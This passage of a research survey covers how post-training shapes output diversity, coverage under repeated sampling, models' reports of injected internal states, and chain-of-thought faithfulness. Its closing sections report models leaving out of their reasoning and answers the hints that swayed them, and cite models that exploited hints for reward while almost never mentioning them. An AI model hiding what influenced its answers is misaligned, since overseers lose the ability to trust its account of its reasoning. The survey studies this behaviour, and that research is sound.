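Suppose RLHF would split two perspectives 99 to 1 and the target is an even split. With λ equal to β, the split is 91 to 9, and with λ nine times as large as β, it is 61 to 39. Answers within each perspective keep the relative probabilities they would have under RLHF, so the model can still favour the better-written ones.

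An AI judge rates the stance of each sampled answer, and the penalty applies to the ratings pooled over all relevant prompts. In two small runs, the KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67, while training still raised the reward on a different dimension. Because the ratings are pooled, a model could meet an even target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest, so everyone who asked a particular question would get the same view. Dierking and colleagues consider this arguably the more natural target, and they leave open whether the method preserves steerability.

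### Repeated sampling after RLVR

For reasoning models, the question is whether training erases correct solutions or only makes them harder to elicit. Developers train these models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which involves no human ratings, so the results are not evidence about the effects of human feedback.

Researchers measure access to correct solutions with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

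$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the original model solves each problem 10 per cent of the time. After RLVR, the model always solves one and never solves the other. This raises the average score on a single attempt from 10 to 50 per cent. With seven attempts at each problem, the original model is slightly ahead, at 52 per cent, and with 50 attempts it scores 99.5 per cent, while the trained model remains at 50 per cent.

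*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern in a real training run. As RLVR continued, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but pass@256 steadily fell. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the original model still overtook the trained one when both were given enough attempts per problem. Here too, a KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) did not preserve variety. It left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

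### Questions gained and lost

An average score can hide which questions a model has gained or lost the ability to answer. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared models question by question before and after RLVR, with 256 to 16,384 attempts per question. The tests covered mathematics, science, logic, factual questions and programming. The table shows five of the paper's eight comparisons.

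| Model after RLVR | Solved before and after | Only after | Only before | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

All eight models lost more questions than they gained. Some of these changes are luck, because a model that solves a question once in 10,000 attempts may or may not solve it in a given run. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 175 questions and gained 48, which is far too uneven to be luck alone, whereas the differences for Phi-4 and OLMo could be due to chance.

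ProRL began from a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had already put through SFT on R1's answers. Wu and colleagues call this the base model, but the outputs ProRL lost relative to it show the effect of further RLVR, not of post-training as a whole.

Lucky guesses may inflate the number of questions that the models solved before RLVR. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, ProRL's starting model solved 93 per cent of the problems within 8,192 attempts, and an earlier version of ProRL solved 83 per cent. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would almost certainly find the right one in that many attempts. A model that has settled on one wrong answer makes fewer lucky guesses, so it would seem to have lost the ability to solve a problem whose answer the original model had only guessed. Lucky guesses are less of a concern for programming tasks, where a random attempt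 rarely passes the tests.

Wu and colleagues also measured the probability the models assigned to correct reasoning written by other systems. They took AIME 2024 problems that only the starting model had solved and computed perplexity on Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning. Perplexity was 1.70 for the starting model and 2.12 for ProRL, so the typical probability of each token fell from 59 to 47 per cent. The reasoning became less accessible, but it is hard to call it erased when its steps are still this likely.

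For most users, RLVR's gains matter more than its losses. On one set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL solved 96 per cent on the first attempt and its starting model solved 12 per cent. Both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts, but few people sample thousands of answers. The losses matter more to developers who rely on sampling to find new solutions, including for later rounds of training.

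Some kinds of training do not reduce coverage. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways. SFT maintained or increased the number of questions solved on all six tests, while DAPO, a variant of GRPO, reduced it on four. On one of these tests, DAPO scored higher with a single attempt (41 per cent against 36), but SFT scored higher with 256 attempts (67 against 55). In the Olmo 3 models, SFT had removed most of the variety in the answers. The two findings are compatible, because a model can learn to solve new problems from example solutions even as its answers to each problem become more alike.

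### Counter-results and attempts at prevention

*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed clearly ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grew, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model's lead narrowed. This is weak evidence against a loss of coverage, because the test stopped at 16 attempts and some of the reversals that Wu and colleagues found appeared only after hundreds.

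Changing the training can prevent the loss of coverage, which is a better reason to doubt that RLVR must reduce it. *The Choice of Divergence* replaces the usual reverse KL penalty with one that keeps comparing the model with answers sampled from its starting version, a form of rehearsal. This improved both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and database queries. *PRISM* (2026) trains the model to produce varied answers on demand before reinforcement learning starts. In mathematics and programming, this avoided the collapse that followed ordinary SFT.

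Longer training can do more serious damage. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models with five RLVR recipes, two of which included a divergence penalty. With all five, accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. As the collapse progressed, the models became less able to produce distinct ways of solving a problem when prompted for them. Of the RLVR results here, this comes closest to showing erasure, because the models failed even when asked. But prompting alone cannot rule out that a little retraining would bring the strategies back.

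Huang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of training, that no penalty of fixed strength can prevent concentration if one strategy's reward advantage is large enough. The formula for the RLHF optimum implies the same. A rehearsal penalty may therefore work in one training run and fail in a longer one. Their method, Mesh Learning, gives the model a list of different strategies for each problem and limits how far any one can outgrow the others. It remained stable where the other recipes collapsed and scored up to 13.4 percentage points higher.

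### Two-way choices and whole texts

Llama's steerability returned after brief training, but tuned Llama 2 and OLMo models still predicted text worse than their base models, even after further training on the same kind of text. These results are compatible because the tests differed greatly in difficulty.

In a two-way choice, the model only has to give the right answer more probability than the wrong one. One rule, such as "choose the answer that fits the description", is enough for every question. Perplexity, however, depends on the exact probability the model gives to every token in every kind of document. Two models that give the right answer probabilities of 51 and 95 per cent both pass a two-way test, but their losses are 0.67 and 0.05.

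The recovered Llama models show that a model can pass the recognition test and still predict text poorly. When a prompt asked for the letter A or B, the original model put more than 90 per cent of its probability on those two letters. After recognition training, seven of the twelve models put less than 20 per cent on them, probably in part because the training had asked for whole sentences. These seven still passed because the scoring only compared the two letters with each other, but they would predict text badly at that position. Even if the entire 20 per cent were on the right letter, the loss would be 1.6, more than twice the loss from giving each letter 50 per cent.

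Recognition training therefore restored a broad distinction between two perspectives but not good text prediction, even on the same prompts. Spectrum Tuning came much closer to restoring the base models' probabilities, but only on certain kinds of task. The remaining perplexity gap on arbitrary text could mean that the original tuning erased some detail, or that the retraining was too short or used the wrong data.

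## Whether tuning creates or suppresses reports of internal states

Tuning can suppress outputs that a base model produces readily, such as unrhymed poems or one side of an argument. If it also suppresses accurate statements about a model's own internal states, a base model would be a better source of information about those states than the assistant built from it. But tuning might instead create such statements, since pretraining trains a model only to predict text written by others.

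Ordinary conversation cannot settle whether tuning creates or suppresses reports of internal states. Pretraining text is full of people describing their own thoughts, so a language model can write a convincing description without drawing on its internal state.

### Four criteria for introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, sets four conditions for counting a model's description of its internal state as introspection. For each condition, the table gives a reply that fails it.

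| Criterion | Requirement | A reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true. | A model claims to know something that it does not know. |
| Grounding | A different internal state would have led to a different description. | A model correctly calls itself a transformer, but only because its training taught it to. |
| Internality | The state affects the description through internal activity, not through text the model has already written. | A model brings up bread in sentence after sentence, then concludes that it must be thinking about bread. |
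| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state before it puts the state into words. | An experimenter pushes a model towards the word "love". It starts its answer with "I am thinking about", and "love" comes out next. |

The fourth condition is the hardest to test, and Lindsey does not claim to have shown directly that any model meets it. He tests it indirectly by asking the model whether it detects an unexpected thought. A tendency to say "love" does not by itself produce the answer "yes", so there must be some further step between the tendency and the reply.

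Other definitions are less strict. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires only an accurate description of an internal state and a causal process linking the two. The reply about love could meet this definition.

### Concept injection

Lindsey checks a model's reports by putting a known state into it, a method he calls concept injection.

As a transformer reads text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers for every token. Lindsey recorded this list at one layer just before the model answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average list for the same request about other words. The difference, $v$, is a pattern that represents bread. In a new conversation, he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activity on some trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials he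 added the pattern to the layer's numbers, $h$, from just before the question until the end of the reply:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The strength α has to be moderate, because the model detects nothing when it is too low and writes nonsense about the concept when it is too high.

A reply counted as a success if it was coherent and said yes before naming the right concept. This order matters for internality because a model that has already written "amphitheaters" can infer the injection from its own text. One reply denied any injected thought, then changed its answer after writing the word. Another denied an injection of "ocean" but also said that the ocean remained calm.

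Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest models in the study, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which puts their underlying false-alarm rate below about 3 per cent.

Lindsey also tested some simpler explanations. Injection did not make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. To check whether the model was claiming detections just to talk about the concept, Lindsey used a prompt that let it discuss any concept after saying no. It still reported detections in 18 per cent of 50 trials. Injecting random patterns produced only 9 detections in 100 trials, even at a much greater strength.

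In another experiment, Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he injected the pattern for "bread" before the forced word, the model apologised less often and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the pattern after the word had no such effect, so the model's claim about its intention depended on an earlier internal state.

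### Three kinds of Claude model

Lindsey compared the released models with some base models and with unreleased "helpful-only" versions. A helpful-only version comes from the same base model as its released counterpart but is post-trained to avoid refusals, with less weight on honesty and harmlessness.

The base models often claimed to detect a thought when there was none, and none scored above zero once Lindsey subtracted false alarms from correct reports. Some helpful-only models also gave many false alarms, but the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 gave significantly more correct reports than false alarms. Lindsey notes that some older released models had been reluctant to take part. Post-training therefore affected both whether a model could tell if a thought was present and whether it was willing to answer. The comparison cannot show which stage of post-training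 was responsible, because Anthropic doesn't publish its intermediate models.

### The stage at which detection appears

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Lindsey was one of the researchers, so this is not an independent check. The team injected 500 concepts into Google's Gemma 3 27B. The table gives the results for the base and tuned versions, and its last two columns are calculated on the assumption that half the trials had an injection.

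| | "Yes" with injection | "Yes" without | "Yes" answers that are right | Other answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | about 40% | 42% | 49% | 49% |
| Tuned | 38% | 0% | 100% | 62% |

The two versions said yes about equally often when there was an injection, but differed in how often they said yes when there was none. A "yes" from the tuned model was good evidence of an injection, but a "no" was only slightly better than chance because the model missed most injections.

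The base model's 42 per cent may simply be a reasonable prediction of text. The prompt describes an experiment with injections in half the trials, and the subject in a transcript of such an experiment would say yes about half the time. The tuned model behaved similarly outside its usual role. It also started to falsely report detections when the researchers asked for a story about an AI or turned the conversation into one between Alice and Bob.

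Macar and colleagues tested versions of Olmo 3.1 32B that its developers had saved after each training stage. The base and SFT versions gave many false alarms and did not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. The DPO version was the first to do so, and it gave almost no false alarms. To find out why, the researchers trained the SFT version further on 5,000 preference pairs, varying how they used the pairs. Scores are the "yes" rate with an injection minus the rate without one, in percentage points.

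| Model or further training | Score |
|---|---|
| Developers' SFT version | −11.5 |
| Developers' DPO version | +9.8 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 |
| DPO with the labels shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the labels reversed | −21.8 |

Some scores are well below zero, possibly because injections garbled some replies and the judge counted a garbled reply as a "no".

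Training the model to imitate good answers did not produce detection. Macar and colleagues credit the contrast between better and worse answers, but shuffled pairs also contain a contrast, so the labels must be correct too. DPO also worked when applied directly to the base model, with a score of +8.4. The subject of the pairs mattered less, since training only on pairs about code, mathematics or non-English text was enough, and no single subject was necessary.

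This is surprising, because choosing the better of two programs does not obviously teach a model to notice changes in its own activity. The researchers did not identify the reason. The same method had badly damaged calibration in the Mistral family, so preference training can make a model's "yes" to this question more reliable while harming its calibration.

The evidence is weaker outside Olmo. When the researchers applied DPO to the Gemma base model, the best score was +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's own tuned version, so most of Gemma's ability came from something else in its post-training. The effect in Olmo is also modest, since its DPO version detected an injection and named the right concept in only 3.5 per cent of trials.

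### A default answer of "no"

In the tuned Gemma, Macar and colleagues found components, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering "no". The gates are most active when there is no injection. An injected pattern activates many weaker components in earlier layers, which together turn the gates down, allowing the model to answer "yes". When the researchers reset the most influential gates to the levels they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

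The main gate responded much more weakly to injections in the base model, which suggests that post-training built the mechanism rather than just making the model more willing to use an existing one. Narrowing a model's outputs can also improve its reports. The tuned model almost always answers "no" to the question, so a "yes" is evidence of a strong internal change. A "yes" from a base model that gives both answers freely is weaker evidence.

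In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how information about an internal change reaches a model's answer. They injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or made no change, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They read the answer from the first token's probabilities, so the model could not infer anything from text it had already written. Averaged across prompts, tuned versions of Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B named the right position in 54, 44 and 66 per cent of injection trials, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the positions. Results varied widely between prompts. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama wrongly reported a position in 87 per cent of the trials without an injection.

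Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. Zou and colleagues found that 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers, 3 to 4 per cent of the total, affected whether the model reported any position, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer affected which position it reported. When the researchers combined the gate heads' output from an injection at one position with the router heads' output from an injection at another, the answer usually followed the router heads. When they reset the gate heads to their values without an injection, the model mostly answered "none", even if the router heads still carried the position.

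The two studies use "gate" for different parts with opposite effects. Gemma's gates make "no" more likely and have to be turned down. Macar and colleagues also found that no individual attention head was critical. The different tasks may explain this difference between the studies, because finding a change at one earlier token requires moving information to the end of the prompt, which only attention can do. Zou and colleagues tested no base models, so their results do not show whether tuning created the gate heads.

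### Refusal and denial

Post-training also teaches many assistants to deny that they have thoughts or internal states. Macar and colleagues suspected that this habit hides some real detections. When they weakened the tuned Gemma's tendency to refuse, it detected injected concepts in 64 per cent of trials at a fairly low injection strength, up from 11 per cent, and both detected and named them in 24 per cent, up from 5 per cent. False alarms also rose, from 0 to 7 per cent. Four other models showed the same effect to differing degrees, and Olmo's detection hardly improved at the same low strength.

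The claim that refusal training suppresses introspection is an inference from these results, because the researchers changed finished models and did not compare one model before and after refusal training. The habit of refusing also helps by preventing false reports. The gates remained after the change, so the default "no" is not just a form of refusal.

Other experiments also suggest that tuned models detect more than they report. Macar and colleagues trained one fixed pattern on 400 concepts and added it to Gemma's activity. This raised detection of 100 new concepts by 75 percentage points without any false alarms. They believe the pattern amplifies an ability the model already had, although it was trained on thousands of correct reports and could have added a new one. They also describe a study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026), *Latent introspection*, in which a Qwen model's detection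 rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work. This involved no training, so the model must already have had the ability.

### Detection without knowledge of content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models detect that something has changed without identifying what. They tested the tuned models Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B on 821 concepts.

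| | Best detection rate | Best naming rate | False alarms | Wrong guesses that were "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 | 21% |

With so few trials, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as 10 and 6 per cent.

The models' wrong guesses had no evident connection with the injected concept. If the models had partial access to the content, a wrong guess for "violin" might be "trumpet". The guesses instead show mode collapse inside a self-report. They tended towards common, concrete, pleasant things such as "apple", which is also Qwen's answer to "Name a word", with a probability of 97 per cent.

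Three further experiments separated detecting an injected concept from naming it. When the researchers made the model write the concept's name earlier in the conversation, naming improved more than detection. When they stopped the injection before the reply began, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often, at least for injections in the later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's replies, while correct ones appeared after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Correct names therefore seem to come largely from the injection's ordinary effect on what the model writes. This weakens Lindsey's success rate as a measure of introspection, because the model must name the concept correctly, as well as detect it, to count as a success.

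Lederman and Mahowald were also less able than Lindsey to rule out a bias towards "yes". At many layers, an injected Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed in 29 per cent of replies to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so the bias does not explain all of those reports.

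In trials where the models denied an injection, the researchers estimated what the models would have answered at each layer. In the middle layers, injection often raised the odds of "yes" over "no" by a factor of 10 to 1,000, but the last layers reversed this. Injection made "yes" less likely on ordinary questions whose answer was no, so it did not bias the models toward "yes" in general. In a 2025 blog post, Theia Vogel reported a similar hidden shift in the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, but its size depended largely on the wording of the prompt. This small, unreviewed test cannot show whether base, chat or programming versions of a model report their internal states best.

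### Injected thoughts and strange prompts

Even genuine detection may not be introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two requirements: the task must be impossible to solve from the input alone, and the model must represent something about its own states, not just be affected by them. Their comparison is a simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold, which could be very accurate without monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

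One earlier kind of experiment failed the first requirement. Researchers had labelled sentences according to a model's internal activity, shown the model some examples and asked it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that saw only the input words did at least as well. When they changed the labels to no longer match the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

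Concept injection meets the first requirement, because the text is the same with and without an injection. To test what the models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection but a strange prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the usual test, often classified these trials as injections.

That result alone is inconclusive, because a strange prompt also changes a model's internal state, and the only other answer available was that nothing had happened. A more informative test let the models choose between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and no intervention. Llama performed near chance and leaned towards "injected thought", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also passed the usual test and failed this one.

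Singh and colleagues find the evidence for introspection insufficient but do not conclude that models lack it. They add that training could probably teach models to separate the two cases. Zou and colleagues reject the contrast between detecting an anomaly and introspecting. They count a report as introspective access if an internal change causes it through an internal route and the report is not just a direct translation of that change into words.

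The disagreement is partly about a definition, but the three-way test has a practical consequence whichever definition one prefers. If a model says somebody has tampered with its thoughts, a user can take this as a sign that something is unusual, but not as good evidence of tampering, because an odd prompt can produce the same reply.

### Information held and information reported

The results so far suggest that base models cannot report internal changes. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested base models differently in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They gave Olmo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, changed its internal activity on one of them and asked it which one. Guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time. They then compared the model's answer with that of a linear probe trained to identify the sentence from the model's activity at the end of the prompt.

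| Stage of pretraining | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in pretraining, the location was easy to read from the network, but the model could not report it. By the end of pretraining, the model usually could, without any post-training. Rubin and colleagues cite Fornasiere and colleagues (2026), who also found this kind of ability emerging during pretraining.

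The 89.6 per cent figure is a best case. The change was four times the typical size of the model's activity, and the researchers picked the layer and strength at which the released base model did best. When they made a change of the same strength at a later layer, the probe found the right sentence in 83 per cent of trials, but the model did so in only 38 per cent.

A network can hold this information without having learned anything. Before any training, when the network's weights were still random, a probe could find the altered sentence in 37 per cent of trials, because the change leaves a trace that travels through the network. Reading out such a strong trace does not require a general ability to inspect one's own computation, so a model that passes this test might still be unable to report its reasons or its uncertainty.

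### Whether base models are worse or only less stable

Base models do worse than tuned models on the yes-or-no question, and the greater variation in their replies doesn't explain the gap. If their reports were accurate on average and only unreliable one at a time, many samples would show them saying yes more often with an injection than without one. Sampling showed no such difference in the Gemma or Olmo base models, and Lindsey found no positive result in any of the Claude base models he tested.

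Olmo's base model could still locate a strong change in its internal state, which shows that pretraining alone can connect an internal state to an answer. Picking out the affected sentence from nine may be easier for a base model than saying whether a change occurred, because the question presupposes a change and the model only has to choose the sentence that stands out. To say whether anything happened, the model needs a standard for what is normal, and preference training seems to supply one by making "no" the default.

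If the base model is only predicting how the experiment's transcript would continue, its "yes" rate should follow the injection rate stated in the prompt. Telling it that injections occur in 20 per cent of trials would then lower its "yes" rate from 42 to about 20 per cent, whatever the experimenters did to its activity. Giving the nine-sentence task to the base, SFT and DPO versions of Olmo would also show whether tuning improves the ability to locate a change or only the answer to the yes-or-no question. Rubin and colleagues tested only base models on their task, and Zou and colleagues tested only tuned models on theirs.

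There is currently little reason to prefer a base model's account of its internal states. Tuned models seem to underreport what they detect, but where researchers have asked both versions the yes-or-no question, only the tuned version's answers carried information about the injection.

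## Whether narrowing makes a model's account of its reasoning unreliable

Few users will ever ask a model whether somebody has injected a concept into it. They are more likely to ask why it gave a certain answer, and there is an argument that tuning must make the reply unreliable:

1. Tuning narrows a model's outputs.
2. The narrowing removes or blocks information that the base model had.
3. A model needs that information to give an account of its reasoning.
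4. The account is itself an output, so tuning narrows it too.
5. A tuned model therefore cannot fully represent or report its reasoning.

The first claim is largely true, although the amount of narrowing depends on the task and the training data. The second is partly true. Tuned models predict arbitrary text less well than their base models, and researchers have found this hard to reverse, but different prompts or brief retraining brought back many other outputs. Even if tuning had permanently erased all of this information, the conclusion would follow only if self-reports depend on it.

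### Knowledge of texts and knowledge of oneself

If a user asks the tuned model in the coin-flip example, which gives heads 99 times in 100, how likely it was to say tails, the right answer is 1 per cent. An answer of 50 per cent would describe a fair coin or the base model instead of the tuned model. In this case, using the 50/50 distribution that tuning suppressed would make the self-report less accurate.

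A tuned model needs general knowledge to describe itself. For example, it needs some concept of being influenced by authority to report that a professor's opinion influenced its answer. But such concepts are common in ordinary text, and a model can keep them even as its probabilities for the next word of a news story get worse. General knowledge is also not enough to identify what produced a particular answer. The model also needs information about its present computation, and skill at predicting other people's sentences does not provide it.

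The loss of varied wording might matter more, because a model that strongly prefers common descriptions may have trouble naming an unusual state. For example, tuned models guessed "apple" for many different injected concepts. This would make some reports vague or wrong, but it wouldn't make all of them unreliable.

A small experiment shows that a tuned model can answer questions about itself with information that no base model had. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 ordinary prompts with randomly chosen words. They then asked it to predict its first or second word, a question that had not come up in training. Its predictions improved, and pretraining could not have taught it the random words. However, the model may have learned to associate each prompt with a word and then produced that word whatever the question. The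 researchers also limited its answers to the 50 words used in training. The result therefore does not show that the model was monitoring anything.

### Predicting one's own answers

Even if a model has information about its own behaviour, it may not have special access to itself, because an observer might have the same information. Naphade and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues (2024) for a strict definition of introspection, which requires access to information that is not available from the training data. One test is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than other models do. Kadavath and colleagues applied this test to confidence.

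The comparison is necessary because mode collapse makes self-prediction easy. A model that outputs "heads" 99 per cent of the time can predict its next answer with 99 per cent accuracy, while a model that gives both answers equally often can't do better than 50 per cent. But anyone who has read a few of the first model's replies could predict "heads" just as well, so its higher accuracy is not evidence of greater self-knowledge.

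Naphade and colleagues made this comparison on four tasks:

- predicting a particular word of a reply before writing it
- predicting which side of an ethical dilemma the model would choose after reasoning
- working out which of five similar questions had led to a given reply
- guessing a secret word from clues written by another copy of the same model

On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), which is modest evidence of special access. The comparison included only fully tuned assistants, so it doesn't show whether tuning increased or reduced that access. The clue task also barely distinguished the models, since nearly all scored above 90 per cent.

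The researchers make a stronger claim about ethical dilemmas, saying their result "definitively shows" that models have access to their longer-term behaviour. They let a model reason about each dilemma ten times and averaged its choices. They then asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would eventually choose. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were.

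A simpler possible explanation is that asking a model about its eventual decision prompts it to consider the dilemma more carefully, which requires no self-knowledge. The researchers' analysis of Qwen3-32B is compatible with this. They found that the model spread its attention over more of the text when it had to predict its choice, and they suggest that this led to a broader analysis of the dilemma. Asking the model what some other careful reasoner would choose might separate the two explanations. If those answers were just as close to the model's own eventual choices, the result would not depend on self-knowledge.

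### What a model can put into words

A model might predict its answers correctly without having access to how it produces them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) examines which of the concepts active inside Claude models the models can report.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds an internal pattern for each token in the model's vocabulary. The pattern is one that tends to make the model more likely to write that token, either immediately or later. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the list of numbers that represents token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $h_{\mathrm{final},t'}$ the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The researchers calculated how a small change in the first list affects the second, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

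$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying a layer's activity by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into token scores gives a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out words the model is ready to use in general, not only those it is about to write in one context.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" ranked high on this list just before the model answered soccer. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model reported that it had thought of rugby. The model also uses this kind of pattern to reason. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to identify the animal as a spider. "Spider" appeared on the list, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer, and replacing its pattern with the one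 for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. So the model also reasons with the representations behind some of its reports.

Much of the model's processing does not use these patterns, which never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in its internal activity. In one test, the model continued a passage whose lines had a fixed width. It broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared on the list, and changing the patterns for numbers did not affect where the lines ended. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared on the list and the model answered correctly. A correct answer about line length therefore doesn't show that the model used the same representation when it broke the line. Self-reports would have this limitation even if a model's outputs were perfectly varied.

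Gurnee and colleagues also compared a post-trained model with its base model. The base model already had and used these reportable representations, but post-training changed what they contained. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain has gone. While the post-trained model was still reading the message, its list included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The base model's list had "pain", "now" and "feels".

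This change might partly explain why tuned models predict text less well, although the researchers did not test this. The model typically has only about 25 of these patterns active at once, so if the assistant's reactions take up more of them, fewer are left for predicting what the user will write next. The change may help with self-reports, because the assistant's assessment of a message is just what it would need to report if asked.

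Post-training also seemed to add some monitoring of the model's own behaviour. The researchers told both models to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept. The concept appeared on both models' lists anyway, and two other kinds of word often appeared with it:

| Word on the list during copying | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| A word beginning with "fail" | 17% of trials | 93% |
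| "damn" | 30% | 82% |

The post-trained model may have registered that it had failed to suppress the thought. Gurnee and colleagues call this interpretation speculative, because the words could be a reaction to the instruction. The words never appeared when the model was told to think about the concept.

In another test, the researchers asked the model to choose between two options, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then made its reply begin with the option it had not preferred. "BUT" appeared much more strongly on the post-trained model's list than on the base model's. Yet in 88 per cent of cases, the model went on to argue for the option it had been given. It represented the conflict without mentioning it, so the argument from narrowing wrongly equates not reporting something with not representing it.

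### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers have found similar omissions in chains of thought. In the usual test, they ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model mentions the hint in its reasoning. They call a chain of thought faithful if it includes what influenced the answer.

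Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged it ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5 per cent) and next lowest for hints that gave a professor's opinion (53.9 per cent). Training method and model family predicted the rates better than model size did. Post-training may therefore matter a good deal, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of narrowing from the other differences between the models.

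Young cites lower figures from Chen and colleagues (2025), who found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning on correct outcomes raised the rates a little before they levelled off. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time. Young also cites Feng and colleagues, who found that reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. These results don't fit a simple rule that more post-training makes reasoning less faithful.

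Missing knowledge cannot explain these omissions, since the hint was in the prompt and affected the answer. In many cases, the model had just written about it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer suggested by a hint, searching the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
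|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The share of cases in which the words appeared only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained the words. A person who reads only a model's answers would therefore miss much of what influenced those answers.

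Young suggests that the cause is training that rewards correct answers, which may teach models to leave hints out of the answer because mentioning them could look suspicious. But a program that checks only whether an answer is correct does not penalise suspicious wording. Human raters might, and training models to imitate short, confident example answers could also teach them to omit hints. The study did not test any of these causes.

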